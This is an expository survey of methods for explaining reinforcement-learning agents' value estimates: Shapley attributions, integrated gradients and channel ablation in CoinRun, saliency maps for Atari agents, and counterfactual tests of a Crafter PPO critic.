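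In the grid above, π_K is north for every set of features, so the return from square 1 is always 8 and both coordinates get a share of 0. In noughts and crosses, the opponent's two squares get the largest shares. The road sign gets a share of 0 because both turns lead to the same return.

A second grid shows how far apart the two kinds of share can be. The agent starts either in a corner square or in the square to its east, with equal probability. A wall blocks the way north from the corner, so the agent has to go east and then north three times. The rewards are the same as before, which makes the four squares on this route worth 6, 7, 8 and 9. If the agent is in the corner and knows neither coordinate, it goes north with probability 6/7, because north is right in most of the squares it visits. It bumps into the wall six times on average before it happens to go east, and its return drops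 from 6 to 0. Beechey and colleagues give the returns for this grid, and the predictions follow from the four values:

| Known features in the corner | Agent's return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.71 |
| x only | 6 | 6 |
| y only | 4 | 6.67 |
| x and y | 6 | 6 |
| **Share of x** | **4** | **−1.19** |
| **Share of y** | **2** | **−0.52** |

Both coordinates have positive shares of the return, because seeing them helps the agent find the way out, but negative shares of the prediction, because they show that the agent is in the worst square on the route. A reader who used the prediction shares to judge what helps the agent would wrongly conclude that seeing the coordinates hurts it.

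A feature can also reduce performance. In the square next to the corner, going north is correct, but knowing only y lowers its probability from 6/7 to 2/3. The share of y there is −0.17.

To measure a feature's importance across the whole task, Beechey and colleagues hide it in every state instead of only one and average the resulting shares over the states the agent visits. In this grid, the averages are 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

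### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The 2025 framework treats these as three separate things to explain, each with its own payoff. Behaviour is the probability of an action, the outcome is the return that the agent actually collects, and a prediction is anyone's estimate of that return. Beechey and colleagues apply all three to a car that passes two junctions. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, but both turns lead to the goal by equally long routes. The second points left and gives 2 miles, and a wrong turn there ends the episode without reaching the goal. The returns from the two junctions are 8 and 9. Direction and distance get equal shares in every case:

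| | Share of the action's probability | Share of the return | Share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 0.25 each | 0 each | −0.25 each |
| Second junction | 0.25 each | 2.5 each | 0.25 each |

Without either feature, the car would turn each way half the time. This does not lower the return at the first junction, but at the second it cuts the return from 9 to 4, and the two features share the difference of 5.

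The averaging gives direction and distance equal shares even if the car follows the arrows and ignores the distances. Each distance appears with only one arrow, so either feature alone identifies the junction and hence the turn. If the analyst instead assumes that the car tosses a coin whenever it can't see the arrow, direction gets the full 5 at the second junction and distance gets 0. The car acts the same under both assumptions when it has full information, so observing it in normal operation can't show which split is right.

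Beechey and colleagues defend averaging by proving that the averaged policy's action probabilities are closer to the original's, in mean squared error, than those of any other policy that uses only the known features. They reject retraining the agent without the missing features because it would then be solving a different problem and might learn an unrelated policy. They also reject feeding it a placeholder such as "unknown" because it never learned what that means. These are good reasons if the aim is to explain the existing agent, but they matter less to a developer who wants to know whether a robot could do without a sensor. The averaged agent in the corner keeps walking into the wall, but the developer would retrain the robot, and it might learn to manage without the sensor.

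Averaged over the states the agent visits, every feature's share of a prediction is exactly zero, and so is its share of an action's probability. In the first grid, for instance, y's share is −0.5 in the bottom two squares and +0.5 in the two above. Because the positive and negative shares cancel, averaging them can't identify a critic's most important feature. Shares of the return don't have to average to zero.

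People can read untested explanations into even correct shares. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues reported that the y coordinate of a simulated taxi mattered more to its performance than the x coordinate. They explained that seeing y kept the taxi from trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place, which carries a penalty. The explanation sounded reasonable, but in 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates and that x contributed more. They say the original discussion wasn't entirely wrong but had considered only some of the combinations of features that go into a share.

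### The cost of an exact answer

The number of coalitions doubles with each additional feature. Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 board has about 175,000 states and 16 features, which make 65,536 coalitions. Beechey and colleagues describe this as the limit of what they can compute exactly. Shares of the return take the most computation, because each coalition defines a different policy in the state being explained, and each policy's return has to be estimated. Explaining every state of this game would take about 11 billion estimates.

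Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the shares instead. One network learns the payoffs when some features are missing, and another learns the shares from those payoffs. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for shares of the return. They then trained networks to explain the policy's actions on versions with 24 to 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states. Training took about as many updates on the largest version as on the smallest. But nobody can calculate the exact shares for games of this size, so a low training error shows only that the second network's shares are consistent with the first network's payoffs, which may be wrong.

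### What the shares can show about a critic

The 2023 argument limits claims about behaviour and performance, but it doesn't rule out using shares to study the critic itself, and the 2025 framework includes predictions among the things worth explaining. In Minesweeper, opened squares tend to raise the predicted return and unopened squares tend to lower it, which fits the greater uncertainty of a board with many unopened squares. In a small version of Mastermind, the agent's first guess has one letter in the right place. That clue gets a positive share of the return because the agent uses it to choose its next guess. It gets a negative share of the prediction because two codes are still possible, and a different clue would have left only one. These are reasonable findings about what the estimates vary with, and they could help someone check a critic for errors.

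Prediction shares can match behaviour closely in a particular task. Beechey and colleagues describe a game with two dice in which the agent can re-roll either die, both or neither, and wins if the total is 10 or more when the game ends. With a 3 and a 6, the 3 has a share of −0.22 and the 6 has a share of +0.23, and the best policy re-rolls the 3. Across all 36 combinations, a die has a negative share exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. They suggest that such shares could help an agent decide which features to change. However, this match between a share's sign and the best action doesn't hold in general. In the upper row of the first grid, y has a positive share, but the best action changes it by moving the agent to the goal.

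A feature's share can also be zero when the value depends on the feature, or positive when increasing the feature would lower the value. Suppose a critic's only input is the distance to a goal, its values are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 at distances 1 to 5, and the agent visits all five distances equally often. The average value is 3. At distance 3, the feature's share is 3 − 3 = 0, although one step either way changes the value by 1. At distance 1, the share is 5 − 3 = +2, although a greater distance would lower the value.

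In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem is widespread. Their result covers SHAP and integrated gradients, a method based on the slope of the output between a reference input and the actual one. If models are as flexible as ordinary neural networks, two of them can have identical shares for an input but respond in completely different ways to small changes in a feature of that input. Without further assumptions about the model, someone who sees only the shares can't be sure of predicting that response better than by random guessing. This happens because the shares have to add up to the difference from a baseline, so they depend on the model's outputs for inputs that may be very different from the one being explained. The theorem describes the worst case, but the researchers also found failures in experiments on eight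 standard datasets, none of which involved reinforcement learning.

To answer a specific question about a model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated counterfactual tests, like those Naderi and colleagues ran on their Crafter critic. The 2023 argument applies to these tests too. They change the critic's input, but the critic still estimates the value of a policy that sees everything. The tests can therefore show what information the critic uses to make its predictions, but not what the agent needs to see to act well.

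## Attribution experiments: the values of a platform-game agent

Coordinates and dice are ready-made features, but an agent that plays from the screen receives only pixels. A single pixel means little to a person, so an analyst has to find suitable features before dividing a value among them. In 2020, researchers looked for such features inside the network of an agent that plays the video game CoinRun.

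### The game and the agent

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game. The player runs and jumps past moving enemies, stationary buzzsaws and pits of lava, and finishes the level by collecting a coin at the far end. A program generates each level at random, so an agent can't master new levels by memorising a sequence of moves.

The team trained its agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps. At each step the network receives one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. It has no memory of earlier images, so the game paints two small squares in a corner of the screen, and their shades give the agent's horizontal and vertical speed. The image passes through five convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns at every position, and then through several fully connected layers. Nine of the last layer's ten outputs determine the probabilities of the nine actions, and the tenth is the state value. The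 actor and the critic therefore share every layer except the last.

The agent's only reward is a fixed bonus for getting the coin. The value, as a fraction of that bonus, is the probability of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. If the agent is certain to finish in 100 steps, the value is about 0.9. The trained agent failed fewer than 1% of levels.

### Integrated gradients on a hidden layer

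The team worked with the third convolutional layer, because features in the other layers were much harder to interpret. This layer has 32 channels. Each channel detects some pattern and has an activation at every position in the image. The layer cuts the calculation of the value in two:

V(x) = F(A(x))

Here A turns the image x into the layer's activations, and F turns those activations into a value. The task is to divide the value among the activations.

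A simple method multiplies each activation by the slope of F, meaning the rate at which the value changes when that activation changes slightly. This goes wrong when an activation's effect has levelled off. Suppose that F depends on a coin detector c and a buzzsaw detector b:

F = 0.5 + 0.4 × min(c, 1) − 0.1 × b

With c = 2 and b = 1, the value is 0.8. Raising c slightly doesn't change the value, so the slope for c is 0 and the simple method attributes none of the value to the coin, although the value would be only 0.4 without the coin.

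Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the slope along a path. All the activations start at zero and grow in proportion until they reach their actual levels. If a is the list of actual activations, the share of activation aᵢ is

aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

The integral is the average slope as α goes from 0 to 1. The team approximated it with ten points, from α = 0.1 to α = 1. In the example, the slope for c is 0.4 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.2. The coin's share is therefore 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The buzzsaw's share is 1 × (−0.1) = −0.1.

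These shares add up to 0.3, which is the value of 0.8 minus the 0.5 that F gives when both detectors are at zero. That is true for any smooth F, and for networks like this one whose slopes change abruptly at some points. By the chain rule, the rate at which F(αa) changes as α grows is the sum, over all activations, of aᵢ times the slope for aᵢ at that point. Integrating the rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change, F(a) − F(0). Integrating the sum term by term gives the shares. So

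sum of the shares = V(x) − F(0)

The baseline F(0) is the value the network would output if every activation in the layer were zero. The team chose this baseline partly because F(0) was of the same order of magnitude as the agent's average value. But perhaps no screen produces such activations, and a different baseline would give different shares. The limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for this kind of attribution also apply.

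### Grouping the shares into objects

A share for every channel at every position is too much for a person to read. To reduce it, the team sampled a few thousand images from the agent's play and put the shares in a table, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. It then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates every row as a sum of a few recurring patterns of channels. The method can't handle negative numbers, so the team first put the positive and negative shares in separate rows. Most of the resulting patterns consisted almost entirely of one channel.

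The factorisation produces patterns without names, so the team named them by hand after looking at the pieces of game images that activated each one most strongly. The team also tried to generate an image that would activate each pattern as strongly as possible by optimising random noise. This technique works on image classifiers, but here it produced only clouds of colour. When the team reduced the layer to four patterns, it labelled them buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

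The display draws the patterns as coloured circles over the game image, with larger circles for larger shares. Coins usually have positive shares, which raise the value relative to the baseline, and enemies usually have negative shares, which lower it. In one image, the ten largest combinations of position and pattern accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute share, so a reader had only a few objects to consider.

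### A false coin and a false buzzsaw

The team looked for errors at steps where an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. They measured this difference with generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the temporal-difference errors that follow an action and gives less weight to later ones. An extreme result means that something unexpected happened or that the critic's estimate was wrong.

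In one case, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The attributions linked the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. This shape activated the coin pattern. If the agent were certain to finish the level and only the delay affected the value, the same rise would correspond to standing about 30 steps closer to the coin.

In the other case, the value fell from 94% to 85% for one step, about as much as a new one-in-ten risk of death would lower it. The agent's character, drawn in grey-blue, was crouching against a mottled background and activated the buzzsaw pattern. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the character contributed more to the drop.

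Neither error affected what the agent did, which the team attributes to how briefly the errors lasted. A person who saw only the value curve would have noticed an apparent sudden danger that the agent didn't react to, and might have concluded the agent was reckless. With the attributions, the person can see that there was no danger. The diagnosis is still a hypothesis about the network, and a direct test would be to erase the yellow-brown shape and see whether the value returns to 95%. The attributions were hardest to read in the buzzsaw image, where most patterns had large positive and negative shares at once and a good part of the total fell outside all the patterns. The team had no good explanation for this, which is a drawback because people most need explanations for unusual images.

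### Blinding the agent

The strongest evidence for the team's reading comes from editing the network. If a pattern really detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other skills intact. The team changed the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received the part of the activations that lay along the chosen pattern. In symbols, it multiplied those weights by

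P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where v is the pattern, written as a list of 32 channel weights, and I is the identity matrix. Because each pattern is nearly a single channel, the edit amounts to making the next layer ignore that channel. The team then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
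|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw pattern made the agent die from buzzsaws about 34 times as often and left deaths from other causes almost unchanged. Removing the pattern for left-moving enemies raised deaths from right-moving enemies as well as left-moving ones, though enemies can change direction. These results confirm that the team labelled the two patterns correctly and that the agent relies on them to avoid those hazards.

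The experiments also show that the labels are incomplete. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit raised the failure rate only about 39% of the way to that level, and repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% before other abilities suffered. The network must also detect buzzsaws in some way the display didn't reveal.

The edits give less direct evidence about the value. The team found the patterns by dividing up the value, but tested them by counting deaths, which depend on the policy. The edited layer feeds both the actor and the critic, so an edit removes a pattern from both. The experiment shows that reading the critic can locate information that the policy uses, at least when both draw on the same layers. It doesn't show that the policy responds to the value. It also doesn't check the sizes of the shares, since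 a pattern could be essential for avoiding buzzsaws whether its share of the value was −0.02 or −0.2.

### Why a wall can be bad news

Sometimes a share had the wrong sign. In one image, the buzzsaw pattern was bad news at one position and good news at the position next to it. The team's best guess is that this comes from correlations between things that appear together, and it gives a simple example. Every level ends with a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall:

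| On the screen | Network that adds 1 and 1 | Network that adds 3 and subtracts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | +2 | +2 |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 |
| Wall only | +1 | −1 |

If the coin and the wall always come into view together, the two networks' predictions are equally accurate, so training does not favour either network. The attributions would be correct for both, but in the second network they would show the wall lowering the predicted value. A person who concluded from this that the agent dislikes walls would be wrong about its goals. The networks' predictions differ only when someone separates the coin from the wall, as later experimenters did by moving the coin.

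### Readable features need varied levels

The team found interpretable patterns only after training the agent on many different game levels. It proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network usually develops features people can interpret if and only if its training data is varied enough, and that this holds separately for each level of abstraction. CoinRun varies where objects are, but draws them from a small set of pictures and moves them by a few fixed rules. That would explain why only the layer that locates objects was interpretable, while earlier layers seemed to memorise colour arrangements and later ones combined objects in ways the team couldn't work out.

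The argument for "only if" is that people can interpret only general features, and a network trained on few levels doesn't need these because it can memorise the levels. The team is less confident about "if", since the network may never learn a varied feature that doesn't help with the task.

To test the idea, the team trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two of the researchers then judged eight patterns from each agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They looked at whether a pattern kept to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. In the table, each cell gives the first agent and then the second:

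| Training levels | New levels completed | Patterns interpretable, rater 1 | Patterns interpretable, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8%, 64.1% | 52.5%, 15% | 8.75%, 3.75% |
| 300 | 67.0%, 67.6% | 22.5%, 13.75% | 8.75%, 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 74.9%, 73.5% | 11.25%, 15% | 10%, 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 89.9%, 90.4% | 45%, 23.75% | 26.25%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5%, 97.4% | 90%, 53.75% | 56.25%, 72.5% |
| 30,000 | 98.7%, 98.9% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 83.75% |
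| 100,000 | 99.3%, 99.4% | 91.25%, 96.25% | 70%, 77.5% |

All 14 agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so the difference was not visible in their training performance. The value curve of an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly to the end of the level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its patterns picked out irrelevant background objects. The critic with the least general understanding of the game produced the smoothest and most plausible curve, so a plausible curve is weak evidence that a critic understands the game in general.

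The ratings are weak evidence, as the team admits. They were subjective, and for one of the 100-level agents the two raters gave 52.5% and 8.75%. The raters could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value curves. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces selection bias. The rise from mostly unreadable to mostly readable is large enough to remain clear despite a good deal of noise. But it comes from one game and one network design, and the team calls the hypothesis highly unproven.

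### Maps made by blurring the screen

An older approach needs no access to the inside of the network. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small spot of the screen, ran the network again and measured how much its outputs changed. They repeated this across the image to produce a saliency map. Their agents, trained on games for the Atari 2600 console, had one network with both a policy and a value output, so each image gave two maps:

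critic's map = ½ × [V(original) − V(blurred)]²

actor's map = ½ × ‖u(original) − u(blurred)‖²

Here u is the list of scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its position less certain, and if the critic depends on that position, the value changes. Because the change is squared, a blur that lowers the value from 3 to 2.8 scores 0.02, the same as one that raises it to 3.2, so these maps don't distinguish features that raise the value from features that lower it.

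The two maps often highlighted different regions. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted the alien the agent was about to shoot while the critic's map still highlighted one it had just destroyed. The critic's map moved to the new target when the shot was on its way and a reward was near. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, good players open a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the bricks. The critic's map was almost blank until the agent began a tunnel. Within 20 frames it highlighted that end of the wall, and it continued to do so for the next 70. Greydanus and colleagues read this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

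The researchers checked the method in one case where they knew the answer. They added pixels to the top of the screen that revealed an expert player's most likely move, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents got random pixels instead. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps for the agents given hints highlighted the hint pixels. This shows that the maps can reveal a shortcut that isn't apparent from behaviour, but not that an interpretation such as "tunneling mode" is right.

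### Suggesting a hypothesis and confirming it

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* by Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 11 papers that used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Only three came with any further experiment. Some could not be tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then tested a few such claims in versions of the games where they could rearrange the objects. If a Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels, its map should highlight a tunnel wherever it is. They shifted the bricks sideways and also mirrored the whole scene, but the highlighted region did not follow the tunnel.

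Their second game was Amidar, in which the player must cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's character. They froze the score, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers. All these changes reduced the agent's reward, by very different amounts, but the brightness of the score stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. Enemies also seemed brighter when close to the player, but when they measured the distances and then moved the enemies, they found almost no relation between distance and brightness.

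They conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but can't confirm them. The maps may still be accurate. A map may correctly show that the Breakout agent is sensitive to one corner of the wall, and the error may lie in a person's inference from "this corner" to "tunnels". The CoinRun edits are the kind of follow-up needed, because they used a label to make a falsifiable prediction about deaths. The false coin and the false buzzsaw were not tested this way. In 2025, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* still described exploration as the main use of saliency maps on agents.

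### What later tests found

Later researchers have measured how well attributions match what a network computes. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) replaced an agent's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A faithful map should change as soon as the output layer is randomized, but maps made with the blurring method changed little. This happened because the actor's formula adds up changes in the outputs for all actions, and counting only the chosen action largely fixed the problem. The critic's formula has only one output, so it doesn't have this fault, but the test could not check the critic's maps because its agents were Q-learners, which had no separate critic.

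Huber and colleagues also hid the whole screen and uncovered it piece by piece, starting with the pixels that a map ranked highest. With a good map, the agent's output should recover quickly. They measured recovery separately for the Q-value of the chosen action, which mostly reflects how good the state is, and for its advantage. No method did well on both. One method that was best for advantages never highlighted the displayed score in any map they looked at, while the other methods regularly did. That makes sense, since the score reflects how the game is going but is little help in deciding which way to move. A map of what affects the value is therefore a poor guide to why the agent chose an action.

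The results also depended on how the experimenters hid the pixels. On Pac-Man, when they replaced the pixels with black, maps made by covering patches in black scored 3.08 for the Q-value, against 0.53 for random maps. When they replaced the pixels with random noise, the same method scored 0.54, against 0.85 for random maps.

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, object that blurring one spot at a time misses features that matter jointly. For instance, if either a coin or a wall is enough to keep a value high, blurring each in turn does not lower it. They tested whether the highlighted parts of an image lead the agent to its original action. The blurring method's accuracy ranged from 16.9% in Super Mario Bros to 92.7% in a driving simulator. Their own method scored between 87.8% and 99.6%, but they had trained it to find regions that reproduce the agent's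 action, so the comparison favours it.

Integrated gradients has had mixed results on other kinds of network. *FlyHack* (2026) changed the connections of a model of the fly's visual system one at a time and listed the 20 most influential for each of 20 combinations of model and behaviour. Integrated gradients ranked 127 of those 400 connections outside its top 40. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) tested the method on two language models, comparing its scores for changes to the network's internal activity with the effect of undoing each change. The median correlations were 0.58 and 0.68, compared with 0.36 and 0.53 when using only the size of the change. The method's scores are good enough to choose what to test next, but a reader who relied on them without testing would miss important causes.

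None of these experiments checked a game agent's state values against a fully known mechanism. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that explanations of agents can't be verified without one, and note that the hint pixels were the only case in which the blurring method had a known answer. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that reproduces all 64 supported games exactly and also supplies the gradients that attribution methods need. Researchers can now compare an attribution with the true workings of the console and its game programs, but the workings of a neural network trained to play those games are still not fully known.

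## Counterfactual experiments: the values of a survival-game agent

Attribution methods start from a value and look for what produced it. An experimenter who knows a game's rules can also change something that should affect the value and check whether the critic's estimate moves in the right direction. Naderi and colleagues did this in Crafter, where the rules often determine which of two states is better.

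### The game and the agent

A Crafter player gathers materials, makes tools, fights off zombies and skeletons, and has to eat, drink and sleep to stay alive. The game has 22 achievements, and the player earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. Many achievements depend on earlier ones: mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, and mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. The player has at most 9 health points, each worth a reward of 0.1. The game generates a new world for every episode, and the player sees only a few cells in each direction.

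The researchers trained their PPO agent in Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs up to 250 times faster. They ran PPO for 100 billion steps but studied the agent from the 10-billion-step mark, when gains from further training had begun to shrink. *Craftax* (2024), which introduced the rewrite, reports that PPO averages 90% of the optimal reward after only 1 billion steps. The agent completed most achievements in nearly every episode, but it collected a diamond in only about a third of them and ate a ripe plant in about a fifth. The researchers then froze the networks and recorded 10,000 new episodes, with a median length of 632 steps, to supply states for their tests.

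### Why the value falls during an episode

The critic's estimates drop to near zero as the agent runs out of achievements to collect. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, so the critic has to estimate what is left from the current observation alone. Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic used the inventory, the materials and tools the agent is carrying. A stone pickaxe in the inventory, for example, shows that the agent has already earned the reward for making one. The researchers took a state with an empty inventory and added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe one after another. The estimated value generally fell, even though a better-equipped player can do more.

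For a larger test, they took two states from each of the 10,000 episodes, one a fifth of the way through and the other four fifths, and swapped all 12 inventory entries between them, leaving health, terrain and nearby creatures the same. They predicted that the late inventory would give a lower value than the early one in both surroundings, and this held for 89.1% of the pairs. So the critic does treat a full inventory as a sign that little reward is left.

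They also describe the inventory as the dominant signal, which the test doesn't establish. Each comparison holds the surroundings fixed, so the surroundings could have a much larger effect than the inventory without changing the results. A test of dominance would compare a late inventory in early surroundings with an early inventory in late surroundings.

Discounting also accounts for part of the flat stretch. In the episode the paper illustrates, the agent had nearly everything except the diamond by step 300 and found the diamond at step 610. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is certain to come 310 steps later adds only about 0.04 to the value. A value near zero can therefore mean that the next reward is certain but far away.

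### Testing whether the critic has learned the rules

A critic might give a higher value to a state with a diamond only because diamonds and rewards often appear together. To test whether the critic had learned when a diamond is useful, Naderi and colleagues built several versions of the same state and used the rules of the game to predict which should have the highest value. They call this prediction an expected ordering. The success rate is the share of states in which the critic's estimates follow it.

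For the diamond test, they took the moment just before the agent first mined a diamond in an episode and made four versions of it, with and without the diamond and with and without the iron pickaxe. The version with both should have the highest value. They replaced each removed diamond with stone. They also excluded states in which the agent had enough materials to make another iron pickaxe immediately, because the critic's value might then include a reward for the pickaxe as well as the diamond. The iron test has the same design, with iron in place of the diamond and a stone pickaxe in place of the iron one. In the plant test, they replaced the ripe plant in front of the agent with an unripe one.

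The remaining tests concern thirst and hunger. The researchers took states from five steps before the agent's water level rose, set the agent's health to 2 or 9 and its water level to 0 or 9, and either kept the visible water or replaced it with grass. The value with visible water minus the value without it gives the worth of nearby water. This difference should be positive, and highest when health and water level are both low. The food test does the same with cows.

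| Prediction | States | Critic agreed | Random outputs would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late inventory lowers the value in both surroundings | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% | 25% |
| Diamond with iron pickaxe is worth the most | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe is worth the most | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Ripe plant is worth more than unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
| Water adds most at low health and low water | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23% |
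| Cows add most at low health and low food | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23% |

All the results are far above chance. In the water test, thirst had a more reliable effect than health. In 98.5% of states, visible water was worth more to an agent at low health if it was also thirsty. In 85.6% of states, it was worth more to a thirsty agent at low health than at full health. The ripe plant raised the value by 0.65 on average. This is a sensible size because eating it brings an immediate reward of 1, and an unripe plant may still ripen later.

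The researchers repeated some of the tests on earlier versions of the network. The success rates were noisy before the agent had ever collected the relevant item, and they rose as it began to collect it.

### What the orderings leave open

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains a world model, an internal representation of how the game works. The diamond test is weaker evidence for this than its 95.6% suggests. Suppose one critic adds 0.6 for any visible diamond and 0.2 for an iron pickaxe, while another has learned that the diamond is useful only with the pickaxe:

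| Version of the state | Separate bonuses | Mining rule |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and pickaxe | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Diamond only | 0.6 | 0 |
| Pickaxe only | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Both critics pass because both give the highest value to the version with the diamond and the pickaxe. But the first has learned nothing about mining, since a diamond adds 0.6 to its estimate whether or not the agent can collect it. In the second, the diamond adds 0.9 with the pickaxe and nothing without it. The researchers could compare these two differences in the real critic without a new experiment, since they already have all four values for each state. The first kind of critic is unlikely here, because adding tools generally lowered the value in the inventory experiment. The water and food tests avoid the problem because they compare differences.

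A failed ordering is also hard to interpret. The researchers say their method struggles with common resources. The critic typically values stone less when the agent has a wood pickaxe than when it doesn't, although the agent mines stone in almost every episode. But the critic may be right, because an agent without a wood pickaxe apparently has yet to collect the reward for making one, and probably several others. The same effect might explain why iron scored lower than diamonds, since a stone pickaxe is easier to replace than an iron one, but the two tests also used different sets of states.

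Finding out which ordering is correct would require running the policy many times from each edited state and averaging the returns. The paper reports no such check, and PPO critics can estimate differences in value between nearby states poorly. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compared critics' estimates with measured values in language-model reasoning and in FrozenLake, a maze with slippery ice. The estimates often barely changed between neighbouring reasoning steps whose measured values differed sharply. In FrozenLake, the estimates became smoother as the maze grew.

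The edits also introduce other changes. As Naderi and colleagues acknowledge, the agent can mine the stone that replaces a diamond, so that tile isn't neutral. Late-game surroundings may rarely occur with an early-game inventory in play, in which case the critic has had little training on that combination. The diamond states all come from successful runs in which the agent was about to mine, so they don't show how the critic values a diamond further away.

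All the results come from one agent, trained with one random seed. The 95% confidence interval for the diamond test, 94.9% to 96.3%, covers only variation between episodes of that agent. Another training run could produce a critic that values states differently.

### Ending the episode in lava

In 69.0% of the recorded episodes, the agent walked into lava, which ends the episode at once. This can give a higher total reward than staying alive, because lava carries no penalty in this version of the game, whereas an agent that dies slowly receives −0.1 for each health point it loses. An agent with full health and nothing left to collect can gain a reward only by losing health and regaining it, and discounting makes that a net loss. If it loses a point on the next step and regains it ten steps later, the total is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Starving is much worse than walking into lava,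 since an agent that lost a point every ten steps until it died would collect about −0.57 instead of 0.

This loophole may not exist in the original game. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021), which introduced Crafter, lists falling into lava as one way health reaches 0. A fall from full health would then reduce the reward by 0.9. The documentation of EnvPool, a library for running such environments, lists lava in Craftax-Classic separately from death.

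The critic's estimate was negative in 71.8% of the states immediately before the agent entered lava. In 99.2% of them, food, water or energy was at 2 or below, and in 57.2% the agent still had full health. Naderi and colleagues call states with negative values "depressed" and suggest the agent recognised that its health was about to decline. A negative value means only that the critic predicts a discounted reward below zero.

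Negative values could have produced this behaviour during training. No reward follows a step into lava, so its action value is 0 and its advantage is

0 − V(s) = −V(s)

This is positive whenever the value of the state is negative. PPO makes actions with positive advantage more probable, so a critic that gave negative estimates near lava would have trained the actor to step into it. (The finished actor runs without the critic.)

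But the 71.8% is only weak evidence for this account, because the paper gives no base rate. The estimates stay near zero for most of the later part of an episode, so many states unrelated to lava may also have slightly negative values. A figure of 71.8% before lava would be strong evidence if only 10% of all late states had negative values, but almost no evidence if 70% did. The 99.2% needs the same comparison. The size of the values also matters. An agent that is certain to step into lava has an expected return of 0, so an accurate critic's output would be 0, and small errors would determine its sign.

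A state value can also be high just before a fatal step. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes an agent in a small grid where lava ends the episode with zero reward. Late in training, in the state just before the agent stepped into the lava, the Q-value of the fatal action was −0.007, but the state value, calculated from the best action, reached 0.76. The state value was high because the agent could still have stepped away, so it did not indicate that the agent was about to die.

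About 60% of the lava endings in Crafter came before the agent had collected a diamond. Lava ended 78.0% of the episodes with a diamond and 64.2% of those without, but only 35.0% of episodes included a diamond. Discounting fits the endings without a diamond better than Naderi and colleagues' comparison of the agent to people who lose their sense of purpose after achieving all they intended, because the agent hadn't yet collected everything. With a discount factor of 0.99, a diamond that is certain to come more than about 230 steps from now is worth less than the 0.1 that the agent loses with one health point on the next step.

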